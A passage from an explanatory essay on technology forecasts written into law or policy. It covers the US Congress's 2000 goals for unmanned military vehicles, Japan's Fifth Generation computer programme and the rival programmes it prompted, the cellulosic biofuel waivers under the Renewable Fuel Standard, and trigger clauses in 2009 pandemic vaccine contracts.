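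Warner admitted that the dates were a challenge but said that somebody occasionally had to "take out their shotgun and fire it into the heavens" to get attention. The Army then had to plan around dates that were meant to get attention and were not necessarily accurate.

### What the law counted

The act counted a vehicle as unmanned if it was autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, so a tank driven remotely would have qualified. The vehicle also had to be recoverable and reusable, which ruled out the cruise missiles in Kresa's statistic.

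The deep-strike goal covered a small fleet of F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, plus at least 30 new unmanned aircraft that could get through working air defences. The ground goal covered only vehicles the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a programme that had barely started. People often overstated this goal when repeating it. A study for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, took it to cover a third of all future Army systems.

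The mandate came with modest funding. Warner's committee had added $246.3 million for unmanned combat vehicles in May 2000, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), but the final act reserved $100 million, for demonstrations run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, with the Army, Navy and Air Force.

### Future Combat Systems

The Army and DARPA agreed to develop Future Combat Systems in February 2000, eight months before the act directed the Army to plan for more unmanned vehicles in the programme. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new crewed vehicles, robots and drones, all linked by a network. *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)* (Feickert, 2007), a report to Congress, describes them as replacements for the Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry vehicle. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems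 Program* (2012), an Army-commissioned review, calls the programme the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned.

The original agreement provided $916 million for 2000 to 2005, and the Army would decide on full development only in fiscal 2006, after about six years of design work and demonstrations. In September 2001 a task force proposed moving that decision up to 2003, and Army leaders accepted. In 2002 the GAO, Congress's auditor, suggested splitting up the programme, taking more time, or demonstrating more of the technology first, but the Army went ahead with full development in May 2003.

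Estimates of the programme's total cost varied widely. Future Intelligence's *Robot warriors take over the battlefield* (2006) put it at $127 billion, and some later estimates were higher. The Army had spent roughly $18 billion by June 2009, when the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

The Army planned three sizes of ground robot. The Pentagon's test office described their condition in 2004 in *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*.

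| Robot | Weight | Planned number | State in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, for a soldier's backpack | About 14 kg | Up to 1,215 | Similar robots already at work in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Medium, for transport, mine clearing and some combat | 2.3 to 3.2 tonnes | About 1,200, some 300 of them armed | Unable to keep up with troops on rough ground |
| Heavy, for combat and reconnaissance | 4.5 to 9 tonnes | 675 | Still a research project |

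In experiments in 2002 and 2003, robots standing in for the heavy class crossed deserts and snow at a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles. They needed human help about every 2 kilometres, or every 20 minutes (around 6 km/h). The test office expected no prototypes of the planned robots before fiscal 2008, the year in which the first brigade was to receive finished equipment under the 2001 schedule.

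The heavy robots, at about $5 million each before weapons, were also easy to cut to save money. The Army deferred them in 2003 because of their cost, restored them in 2004 and dropped them in 2007, along with two types of drone aircraft. The ground goal depended on the heavy robots more than on any other vehicles, and its deadline was still eight years away.

The crewed vehicles had a separate problem. The Army wanted them light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane, and expected better information about the enemy to make up for thinner armour. RAND concluded that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had disproved this, because no intelligence the Army could then gather could replace physical protection. The robots belonged to the same programme, so they would probably have suffered from this mistake even if they had worked.

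### The DARPA Grand Challenge

DARPA meanwhile found a much cheaper way to test driverless vehicles. In March 2004 it held the Grand Challenge, a race across 142 miles of desert with a $1 million prize. No vehicle got further than 8 miles, and DARPA did not award the prize. It held a second race in October 2005, over a similar distance and with a larger prize. Five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford University won.

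The goal for 2015 looked absurd after the first race but might have looked easy after the second, 19 months later. However, the vehicles in the race had to follow a set route through empty desert, and a combat vehicle has to do much more. The test office's list of unsolved problems included how a robot should escape from danger, what it should do when it loses contact, and how it can avoid harming its own side. The race tested the part of the job that was easiest to score, a weakness it shares with today's AI benchmarks.

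Still, the Grand Challenge was a good way to pay for an uncertain technology, because DARPA owed the prize only if somebody succeeded and everyone could see the result. The Army, by contrast, had committed itself to full development ten months before the first race. Section 220 did not tie its goals to a test of this kind, so neither race affected them.

### Why nobody corrected the goals

Section 220 required the defence secretary to send Congress a single report by 31 January 2001, three months after the act became law, with demonstration schedules, funding needs and cost estimates up to 2030. After that, nobody had to count the unmanned vehicles or explain a shortfall. The section had no review clause and no trigger for changing the goals if the technology fell behind. It also set no penalty for missing the goals, so officials never needed to ask Congress for more time.

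The test office described the robots' limits, the GAO criticised the schedule, and the Congressional Research Service kept Congress informed about the programme. In their 2002 study, the National Academies doubted that ground robots could be ready in time for Future Combat Systems, which needed some of them as early as 2010. They noted that even rudimentary unmanned aircraft, which operate in a simpler environment, had taken more than 40 years to develop. This comparison has held up much better than Kresa's assurance. No rule required anyone to revise the goals in response to these reports.

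Congress could have amended the goals in any of its annual defence acts. Instead, *Senators Love Robots* (2006) quotes a 2006 proposal by the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon should prefer unmanned systems, and should certify that an unmanned system could not do the job before developing a crewed one. According to the same article, when Warner first called for the goals, "Nobody expected it to happen, literally". The best explanation for the lack of a correction is probably that few people had relied on the target, so few had a reason to fix it. The Department of Defense was no stricter, as its roadmap for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 set broad goals and left the metrics to later editions.

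People in the Army found it hard to admit that the plans were too ambitious. According to RAND, leaders had promised so much in public that officials struggled to relax the programme's requirements. Officials also thought that the independent review teams often lacked the expertise, objectivity or standing to influence the programme.

### After the deadlines

The deep-strike goal was not met, and no unmanned deep-strike aircraft was in service in 2010. Before Warner's initiative, DARPA and the Air Force had started a $125 million project to build and fly two unmanned strike aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) still described the successor project, which by then included the Navy, as a demonstration.

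Only vehicles from Future Combat Systems counted toward the act's ground goal, so none could count after the program was cancelled in 2009. People still cited the goal as a general ambition. In 2011 Army generals were still proposing unmanned tanks and more armed robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Budget Cuts Forces Reboot of Army UAS Plan*. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reported that as the deadline approached, Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, acknowledged that the Army would fall well short. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Years later the Army's chief of staff, General James McConville, told Warner's old committee that the Army was "aggressively pursuing" unmanned ground vehicles, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

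### Errors of timing and errors of form

A planner can make an error of timing, by expecting the right machine too soon, or an error of form, by expecting the wrong machine. A later deadline can correct an error of timing but not an error of form, which it may make worse by keeping money in the wrong project for longer.

Congress was clearly wrong about the timing for armoured ground vehicles. In 2020 RAND ran a war game set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, crews in the baseline version, which represented contemporary technology, could control their robotic vehicles only within direct line of sight and without enemy jamming. The act would have accepted remote control, but vehicles that need an operator close by keep fewer soldiers out of danger than Warner had hoped. The forecast was therefore at least five years too early, and probably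 much more than that.

In the air, the main error was about the type of aircraft. The Pentagon rapidly expanded its fleet of unmanned aircraft after 2001, well before the 2010 deadline. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) describes them as relatively affordable aircraft, often based on existing demonstration projects, that carried sensors over places with little air defence. They did not count towards the goal, which required aircraft that could survive against working air defences. Many of the small drones that have become central to the war in Ukraine, and that the Pentagon cited in its 2026 request for autonomous weapons, would not count either, because they destroy themselves when they hit a target and so cannot be recovered.

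Warner correctly expected armies to use machines to keep soldiers out of danger. But Congress defined the goals in terms of the equipment it already knew, stealth bombers and armoured vehicles, and assumed that the uncrewed versions would look much the same.

An ordinary review clause might not have helped much. Reviewers in 2005 would have had the test office's findings and two race results, and might reasonably have moved the ground deadline to 2025, which the Army would also have missed. To see that the mandate was wrong about the form unmanned vehicles would take, they would have had to look at which unmanned machines troops were asking for. In 2005 those were small bomb-disposal robots and surveillance drones.

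The distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. If armies buy robotic tanks in large numbers in the 2030s, the ground goal will look more like a timing error of about two decades.

### What proved useful

The most useful ground robots came from urgent purchases for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. US Central Command, which ran both wars, asked for help with roadside bombs, and three suppliers sent small robots. The Heritage Foundation's *The Pentagon's Robots* reports that thousands of robots were eventually in use there, some costing only several thousand dollars. The military bought them outside the normal budget process, and they did so well that the Department of Defense later had to work out how to fit them into its regular programmes.

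DARPA funded the Grand Challenge to help the Army, but the race had its largest effect outside the military. Civilian companies took up much of what the teams had learned, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project.

Future Combat Systems left less behind. RAND credits it with teaching the Army to plan equipment for a whole brigade at once and with building expertise in analysing networks, but most of the systems that survived its cancellation were cancelled later. The Army got more from its stopgap, the Stryker, a crewed armoured vehicle based on an existing Canadian design. The Army signed the contract in November 2000, first sent the vehicle to Iraq three years later, and had nearly 3,000 of them by 2012.

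## Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme and the rival programmes it prompted

In 1982, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems programme, a ten-year effort based on a forecast about AI. The programme had three stages, with a new plan for each stage and budget talks every year. This was more careful than the approach Congress took two decades later, when it attached no reviews to its goals for unmanned vehicles. The Japanese researchers met their main technical target, but the machines that were supposed to talk, translate and reason in the 1990s never appeared. By then, other governments had used the forecast to help justify programmes of their own.

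### The forecast

In the late 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) thought the country's computer makers had caught up with the West and should start to lead. It asked JIPDEC, a nonprofit computing centre, to work out what kind of machine should come next. About a hundred experts held well over a hundred meetings on the question.

JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) forecast that such computers would be in wide use in the 1990s. (The first four generations ran on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips, respectively.) People would talk to the new machines in everyday language, and the machines would learn, draw inferences, translate, and write programs from a plain description of what the user wanted. They would also raise productivity in farming and fishing, save energy,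 and help an ageing country care for its old people.

The planners of the Fifth Generation programme planned to use logic programming. Normally a programmer writes the steps a computer should follow. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer finds an answer by proving it from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. According to the programme's *Aim of the Project*, this kind of inference over large stores of knowledge would be the core of future computing.

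The other half of the plan was massive parallelism, with many processors working on a problem at once. The planners wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. When the programme was announced, Prolog, the main logic programming language, ran at 40,000 LIPS at best, according to the computer scientist David Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. The target was therefore 2,500 to 25,000 times faster.

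A speed target is easy to check, but it measures only part of the forecast. The planners also assumed that a machine with enough rules and speed would understand language, and measuring inferences per second could not test that assumption.

### Adding up the money

MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to run the programme. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces a budget account, in billions of yen, by Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's deputy directors.

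| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 | 5.5 |
| Final, as planned | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 | 7.0 |
| Added year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | | | 54.6 | 5.0 |

Furukawa gives the total as about ¥54 billion, and the small difference is probably due to rounding in the stage figures. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts it at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar, which is close to the 1992 rate. The yen was much weaker in the early 1980s, so the programme looked cheaper in dollars while it was running.

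The Fifth Generation programme was also cheap by industry standards. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, nearly seven times what MITI spent on the programme in eleven years, at the 1982 exchange rate.

### What ICOT built

ICOT first built a workstation designed to run logic programs, then a series of parallel inference machines, the largest of which had 512 processors. It also wrote an operating system for these machines and a new language called KL1. It then used these to build demonstration programs for designing chips, analysing genes, reasoning about legal cases and proving theorems.

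The machines passed 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), the lower end of the target, but fell well short of the upper end. Warren considered reaching the lower end remarkable given the state of the field in 1981. In 1993 Furukawa expected a large cabinet of processors to reach 1 billion LIPS with chips from about 2000.

The programme delivered much less on everything the public had heard about. Hervé Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that ICOT had come nowhere near the benefits to society that some people had expected. He had never believed in that part of the plan, but he had hoped to see somebody using the technology, and he found little real use. Gallaire had run a European laboratory with much the same aims, so he was not a hostile judge.

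Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept getting faster. According to Warren, by 1992 the best commercial processors matched or beat ICOT's special workstations at running logic programs. He thought commercial parallel machines might also come close to ICOT's largest machines if someone moved the software onto them.

According to Furukawa, the speed of a single ICOT processor quadrupled every three years. If commercial chips improved at the same pace, they would become ten times faster in about five years, since 4^(5/3) is roughly 10. A special machine designed to be ten times faster than existing commercial chips would therefore lose that advantage if it took five years to design and build. Companies like Sun and Intel could also spread the cost of each new chip over a huge number of customers, while ICOT had almost none.

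Ehud Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who had followed the project from the start, reported that the foreign evaluators generally agreed that ICOT's software had less impact because it ran only on ICOT's own special hardware. Some of them called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake.

### What the reviews could change

ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes staged funding that looks well designed. Managers wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, so that it could reflect the results, and the research budget was to depend on achievements. MITI also had to argue its case for the money to the Ministry of Finance every year.

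Through this process, a re-examination midway through the final stage led to the extra year, which allowed ICOT to evaluate and improve the whole system. Researchers also replaced the programme's original main language, Prolog, which tries one rule after another and backs up when a rule fails. Prolog had no way to express several processes running side by side, which is a serious problem for a parallel computer. The ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda designed an alternative, GHC, that commits to a rule as soon as its opening condition holds and drops the others. KL1 was based on GHC.

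The switch made parallel machines practical but removed some of what had made logic programming attractive. Programmers now had to specify how to divide the work, and the language no longer searched for solutions by itself. Warren thought this made KL1 unsuitable for most users, especially those writing the complex knowledge-processing programs for which Japan had started the project.

The larger decisions did not change. ICOT's managers could decide how to build the next inference machine, but apparently not whether to build one. Warren blamed a framework in which officials had fixed the duration, phases, milestones and hardware to be delivered. He thought it was better suited to industrial development and had prevented the changes of direction that advanced research needs.

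Gallaire saw the constancy as a strength. He argued that a laboratory learns more about a new and poorly understood technology by sticking with it and looking at it from several sides, and he recommended that new research centres do the same. This is a good argument for staying with logic programming for ten years, but a poor one for spending ten years building special computers, because the case for them depended on the speed of chips made elsewhere, which was public information.

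ICOT's way of measuring progress may have hidden the problem. Its theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, an excellent speedup, but this only compared an ICOT machine with part of the same machine. Warren wanted ICOT to show that its programs beat the best conventional alternative for the same programming effort. A 1988 stage review that required such a test might have moved the final stage to commercial hardware, though MITI might not have accepted the result.

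### How one forecast became several programmes

The forecast spread beyond Japan almost immediately. MITI presented its plans at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and invited other countries to join. A British delegation of academics, officials and business people attended. Britain's Alvey programme followed, funding computing research from 1984 to 1990. The European Community's ESPRIT programme of joint research between companies and universities also followed, beginning in 1984 and totalling about $5.6 billion.

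Warren separates two kinds of reaction. Alvey and MCC, a research consortium of American companies, were responses to the perceived "threat" from Japan. Scientists at research institutes in Sweden and Germany shared ICOT's vision of logic programming and pursued very similar research.

For a government to feel threatened, it was enough to think that the forecast might be right and that falling behind would be very expensive if it was. The forecast was persuasive in large part because of MITI's reputation, since many Western observers credited its joint research schemes with Japan's rapid rise in computers and chips. But MITI had earned that reputation by catching up with technologies that already worked, which is weak evidence that it could predict one that did not yet exist.

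Once several governments were funding programmes, each could cite the others as evidence that the technology was coming. Their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked, because the programmes stemmed largely from the same Japanese plan. Nobody in London or Brussels had run a new experiment showing that fast inference would lead to machines that understood speech.

The rival programmes were still useful. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven argued that the main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Before 1981, he wrote, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. Alvey and ESPRIT paid them to work together. This collaboration was a good reason to fund both programmes, even without any forecast about AI.

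### Strategic Computing

The American government programme was the most ambitious. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. This is about 2.4 times Ishikawa's figure for Japan's Fifth Generation programme, which had helped to prompt the American one.

Besides Japan, the reasons Roland and Shiman give are the Reagan administration's military build-up and the Falklands War of 1982, which showed how vulnerable large industrial powers were to "smart" weapons. They credit Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, with tying a research plan to both the build-up and Congress's worries about Japanese competition.

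The plan came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He drew it as a pyramid, with chip manufacturing and other infrastructure at the bottom, then microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Progress in each layer was supposed to support the one above. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn did not want to name specific products because he thought the technology too uncertain. Cooper was willing to name them and obtained the funding.

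The programme promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" (software to assist a pilot in flight), and the Navy software for managing battles, according to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology. These promises made the programme easy to explain to Congress, but they also turned an open-ended research plan into a capability forecast for particular machines, against the advice of the person who had designed it.

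Neither the autonomous land vehicle nor the pilot's associate succeeded. Roland and Shiman title one part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A contractor that must give a successful demonstration by a set date has good reason to tune the vehicle to the test road and neglect research that might be useful later.

DARPA changed course in the middle of the programme, which ICOT had not managed to do. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in November 1987, doubted that AI was about to advance quickly and cut AI funding sharply. The programme's leaders later kept the successful parts, dropped the weak ones and renamed the effort "high performance computing". War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls this the programme's eventual collapse. Roland and Shiman see more continuity. In their account, "grand challenges" replaced machine intelligence as the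 goal, but the strategy stayed much the same.

The change moved money away from a failing forecast, and DARPA could make it without waiting for a stage to end. It also made the failure easy to miss, because an agency that replaces a programme's goal and keeps its funding does not have to explain to Congress why the original goal was wrong.

The cut relied on a forecast that AI would not pay off soon, which was not entirely right either. DART, a program for planning military transport that came out of DARPA-funded AI research, entered service in 1991. By an often-repeated estimate, it had by 1995 saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. The estimate sounds generous, but even a fraction of those savings would be a good return. Carnegie Mellon University also began its work on self-driving vehicles in 1984 with Strategic Computing money, and one of its later vehicles steered itself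 almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego.

*ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. On this view, DARPA might have failed to build thinking machines even if it had managed the programme perfectly.

### Who judged the results

Most of the praise for the Fifth Generation came from people with a stake in it. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) shows that the main international review was a closed meeting, chaired by ICOT's research director, for foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project. Shapiro, one of the speakers, jokingly described it as psychological warfare against the two MITI officials in the room. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project one after another and urged MITI to extend it.

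The most enthusiastic reviewer was Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who had been in touch with the project's leaders since 1979. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he judged it an outstanding success. He conceded that an economist would have to call it a "total failure", because its economic impact at the time was probably close to zero, but he thought this was the wrong test for basic research. Admissions like this one and the complaints about hardware are more informative than the praise because they came from people sympathetic to the project.

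A committee appointed by MITI credited the programme with removing bottlenecks in parallel software and achieving intelligent interaction based on large stores of knowledge. The first claim fits what the foreign reviewers saw, but the second is hard to reconcile with Gallaire's report of little real use.

Strategic Computing got a more independent history because DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write one, then withdrew its support. The official who cancelled the contract feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland finished the book without DARPA's money.

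### A failed forecast and a defensible expense

The 1981 plan failed badly as a forecast. Computers that converse, translate and write programs from plain descriptions came into wide use about 30 years later than JIPDEC expected. The plan was also wrong about much of how they would work, because today's systems learn from enormous amounts of text instead of working mainly from rules that people wrote down. The planners were right, though, that such machines would need massive parallelism.

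This does not mean the money was wasted. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics used the wrong measure, because MITI wanted basic research for the benefit of the world and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. The claim that it never had this aim is too strong, since JIPDEC listed meeting international competition among the roles of the new computers and expected the project to help the Japanese computer industry and give the country bargaining power. But the emphasis did shift towards basic research, and MITI let ICOT give its software away.

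The best evidence in the programme's defence is the engineers it trained. Companies lent ICOT most of its staff for three years at a time, and those engineers took what they had learned back to their employers. The New York Times reported in 1992, in a passage quoted by the economist Thayer Watkins, that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Hundreds seems about right, because Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers, and if that was the number at any one time, eleven years of three-year postings would have trained fewer than 400. Gallaire expected Japanese companies to draw heavily on these skills once they began building their own parallel systems.

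Some of the expense is harder to defend. Warren thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into the knowledge-processing programs that were the project's purpose. He judged its achievements to be on a par with those of MCC and the institutes in Germany and Sweden. That is a fair comparison of quality, but it can't show whether ICOT's direction was good, because the two European institutes had chosen nearly the same one.

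Shapiro wrote that ICOT's demonstration programs had shown its approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives, partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting. To find out whether it was better, he proposed that ICOT move its software to ordinary computers and pay about 50 outside research groups, chosen on merit, to use it on problems they cared about. This would have cost ¥500 million a year, a tenth of the programme's average budget. MITI instead funded a smaller two-year follow-on project, which began in April 1993, to move the software to standard Unix machines.

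## Two trigger clauses outside AI: cellulosic fuel and pandemic vaccines

Trigger clauses are easier to judge once officials have used them, as they have in an American fuel law and in European vaccine contracts. The American clause was used to cut a target that Congress had set far too high. Under the European contracts, governments bought many times more vaccine than people wanted during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

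### A target for an industry that barely existed

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005, requires American refiners and fuel importers to use a minimum amount of renewable fuel every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme. Most of the fuel has been ethanol made from corn starch.

In 2007 Congress enlarged the programme and expected most of its later growth to come from cellulosic biofuel, made from plant material such as switchgrass and farm waste. To qualify, the fuel must cause at least 60 per cent less greenhouse gas than petrol or diesel, compared with 20 per cent for ethanol from a newly built corn plant. Nobody was making it on a commercial scale, as Judge Williams recounted in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The act still required 100 million gallons in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion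 in 2022. The 2005 law had required 250 million gallons a year from 2013, and the 2007 act raised the 2013 figure to 1 billion.

### The yearly waiver and the reset

This time Congress allowed for failure, which it had not done with its goals for unmanned vehicles. By 30 November each year, EPA must project how much cellulosic fuel companies will produce in the coming year, based on an estimate from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). If the projection is below the act's figure, EPA must lower the requirement to match it. For 2012 the act required 500 million gallons and EPA projected 10.45 million, so the requirement fell by 98 per cent.

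EPA may then lower the wider targets for advanced biofuel and all renewable fuel by up to the same amount. It must also offer refiners credits to buy in place of the missing fuel, at a price the law sets by formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022).

This waiver depends on a single number. The same law has a more general waiver with vaguer conditions. It lets EPA cut any target if the target would severely harm the economy or the environment, or if the domestic supply is "inadequate". EPA used the general waiver once, for 2014 to 2016. An appeals court ruled that EPA had misread the word "inadequate", and to make up for it EPA had to add 250 million gallons to each of the 2022 and 2023 totals.

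The reset clause required EPA to rewrite the targets for the following years if it cut a target by at least 20 per cent two years running, or by at least 50 per cent in a single year. The clause covered only 2016 to 2022. EPA's first annual standard for cellulosic fuel, for 2010, was about 95 per cent below the act's figure, so it met the condition six years before the clause could apply. EPA did not use the reset until July 2022, when its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022) changed the statutory targets for 2021, which was already over, and 2022, which was half over.

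Amounts in the table are in millions of gallons. EPA's projections and the zero output for 2010 and 2011 come from Williams, and the 2012 output comes from Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013). The act's figures and both 2020 figures are in ethanol-equivalent gallons, which adjust for a fuel's energy content. The others are in plain gallons, but the difference between the units is much smaller than the gaps between the figures.

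| Year | The act's figure | EPA's reduced figure | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 510 (amount used) |

The figures for 2020 match because EPA set that year's requirement in 2022, based on the amount of fuel Americans had used, according to the Congressional Research Service. Setting a target after the year has ended removes the forecasting error, but it can't give companies an incentive to build plants.

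From 2014 to 2022, the volume EPA required never reached 6 per cent of the volume set in the act. The industry still grew quickly, and the requirement rose from 33 million gallons to 630 million. But most of the fuel that counted towards it was compressed or liquefied natural gas made from biogas, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2023) explains. The industry was therefore rather different from the one Congress had described, as well as much smaller.

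### The ruling against optimism

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade body, challenged the 2012 projection in court. EPA had projected 8.65 million gallons and the EIA 6.9 million. Most of the difference was about timing. The EIA assumed a new plant would run at 25 per cent of capacity in its first year, whereas EPA relied on the start-up dates the owners gave. EPA also wrote that it was balancing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry".

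In January 2013 the appeals court in Washington struck down the projection because EPA "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". In a neutral forecast, possible overestimates and underestimates balance out when weighted by probability, but EPA had deliberately chosen a method that favored overestimates. The law required a "projected volume", which the court took to mean a prediction of what would actually happen.

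The court's other reason was that refiners had to pay when cellulosic fuel producers fell short, though refiners could do almost nothing to advance the technology. Courts had earlier upheld rules that pushed manufacturers to develop cleaner diesel engines, because those manufacturers could do the engineering themselves. Williams summed up EPA's message to the cellulosic producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Refiners complained of having to buy credits for "phantom gallons", and in 2012 EPA's projection was nearly 400 times the actual output.

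EPA reasonably feared that a low forecast would depress the market, since a forecast that scares off investors can make itself come true. But an agency that wants to support an industry can ask Congress for subsidies, whose cost is visible. Inflating a forecast to provide that support hides the cost and makes the number useless as a forecast.

The court did let EPA depart from the EIA's estimate and use producers' statements, as long as it treated them with caution. It also let EPA keep the wider target for advanced biofuel, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could plausibly make up the shortfall. Biofuel producers argued that the institute had sued too late, since EPA had used the same method a year earlier. The court disagreed, reasoning that a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied".

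EPA still needs the waiver. The act's figures ended in 2022, and since then EPA has set the volumes itself, under an instruction to choose cellulosic figures that will need no waiver. The Congressional Research Service expected the waiver to become moot. In July 2023 EPA set the figures up to 2025, and in April 2026 it waived part of the 2025 requirement (EPA, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program*, 2026). Production had fallen short again, according to *EPA's Final RFS Set 2 Will Strengthen American Energy Security* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The agency had set the 2025 figure too high even though it had 13 years of practice and was looking only about two years ahead.

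### Contracts that waited for a declaration

A flu vaccine takes four to six months to make once scientists have isolated the new virus, and few companies can make one in bulk. A dangerous bird flu, H5N1, appeared in late 2003, and the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that a pandemic might follow. European governments then began to reserve production in advance. The EU's medicines regulator let companies license a "mock-up" vaccine against another strain, so that much of the testing was done before a pandemic.

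Britain signed vaccine contracts with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter in July 2007, according to *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine 2010), an independent review for the British government. Britain would receive a share of the two companies' output once the WHO declared Phase 6, its highest alert level. It could buy from 30 million to 132 million doses, with the maximum enough to give everyone in the country two.

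A contract that waits years for its trigger can also preserve an old price. France signed contracts with Sanofi Pasteur and Novartis in 2005 that included conditional vaccine orders. The government activated those orders in 2009 based on WHO alert levels 5 and 6, according to evidence given to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Sanofi's 28 million doses cost €6.25 each before tax, and Novartis's 16 million cost €9.34. Novartis told an Assemblée inquiry that its price dated from 2005 and covered the development of a bird flu vaccine.

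The contracts did not guarantee enough vaccine either, because Sanofi had no licence for a mock-up and neither company had enough capacity. On 14 May 2009 France signed a letter of intent for 50 million doses with GSK, with which it had no advance contract. More than half of the French order therefore fell outside the trigger clauses.

### Why the declaration turned on spread

The WHO's phases describe how far a virus has spread and how easily it passes between people. Phase 4 means outbreaks within a community, and Phase 6 means spread around the world. Phase 6 does not measure how ill the virus makes people, as Milon (2011) points out in *Rapport d'information*, a French Senate report on the state auditor's findings.

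Early on, a virus's spread is much easier to observe than its severity. Health officials can confirm within weeks that a virus is circulating on several continents. To measure severity, they must divide deaths by the number of people infected, but many people with mild cases never see a doctor. Hine found that even in June 2009 nobody could predict severity with much confidence. The review recommended work on measuring severity sooner, for example through blood surveys that show how many people have had the virus.

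The planners also had H5N1 in mind. French simulations of an H5N1 pandemic had estimated between 91,000 and 210,000 deaths. A trigger based on spread alone was good enough if any pandemic would be that deadly. The virus that came, H1N1 or swine flu, spread as the plans expected but was mild for most people, killing 342 in France and 457 in Britain.

The WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June 2009, four days before Britain recorded its first death. Britain had wanted to order vaccine sooner. Its scientific advisers had recommended on 8 May that it order as early as possible, and officials were still negotiating an interim deal when the declaration made one unnecessary. Vaccination began on 21 October, more than four months after the trigger.

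### What Britain and France bought

The trigger gave Britain the right to buy vaccine, and ministers decided how much. On 11 May, before officials had set out the options, they chose to buy enough for the whole population, and they confirmed the choice on 17 June. Britain ordered 132 million doses in total from the two companies, David Williams reported in the magazine Public Finance. The French government ordered enough to give two doses to about three quarters of its population.

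| Doses | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 90 million from GSK, plus an order from Baxter | 94.05 million |
| Cancelled | About 55 million from GSK, plus some from Baxter | 50 million |
| Bought | Just under 35 million from GSK | 44.05 million |
| Used | 4.88 million in England's priority groups | 5.9 million |

The English figure comes from The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, which also reported in July 2010 that the health department still held just over 20 million doses for England. France gave about 12 million doses to the WHO. By December 2010, France had destroyed more than 10 million expired doses, and nearly 10 million more were due to expire the next year.

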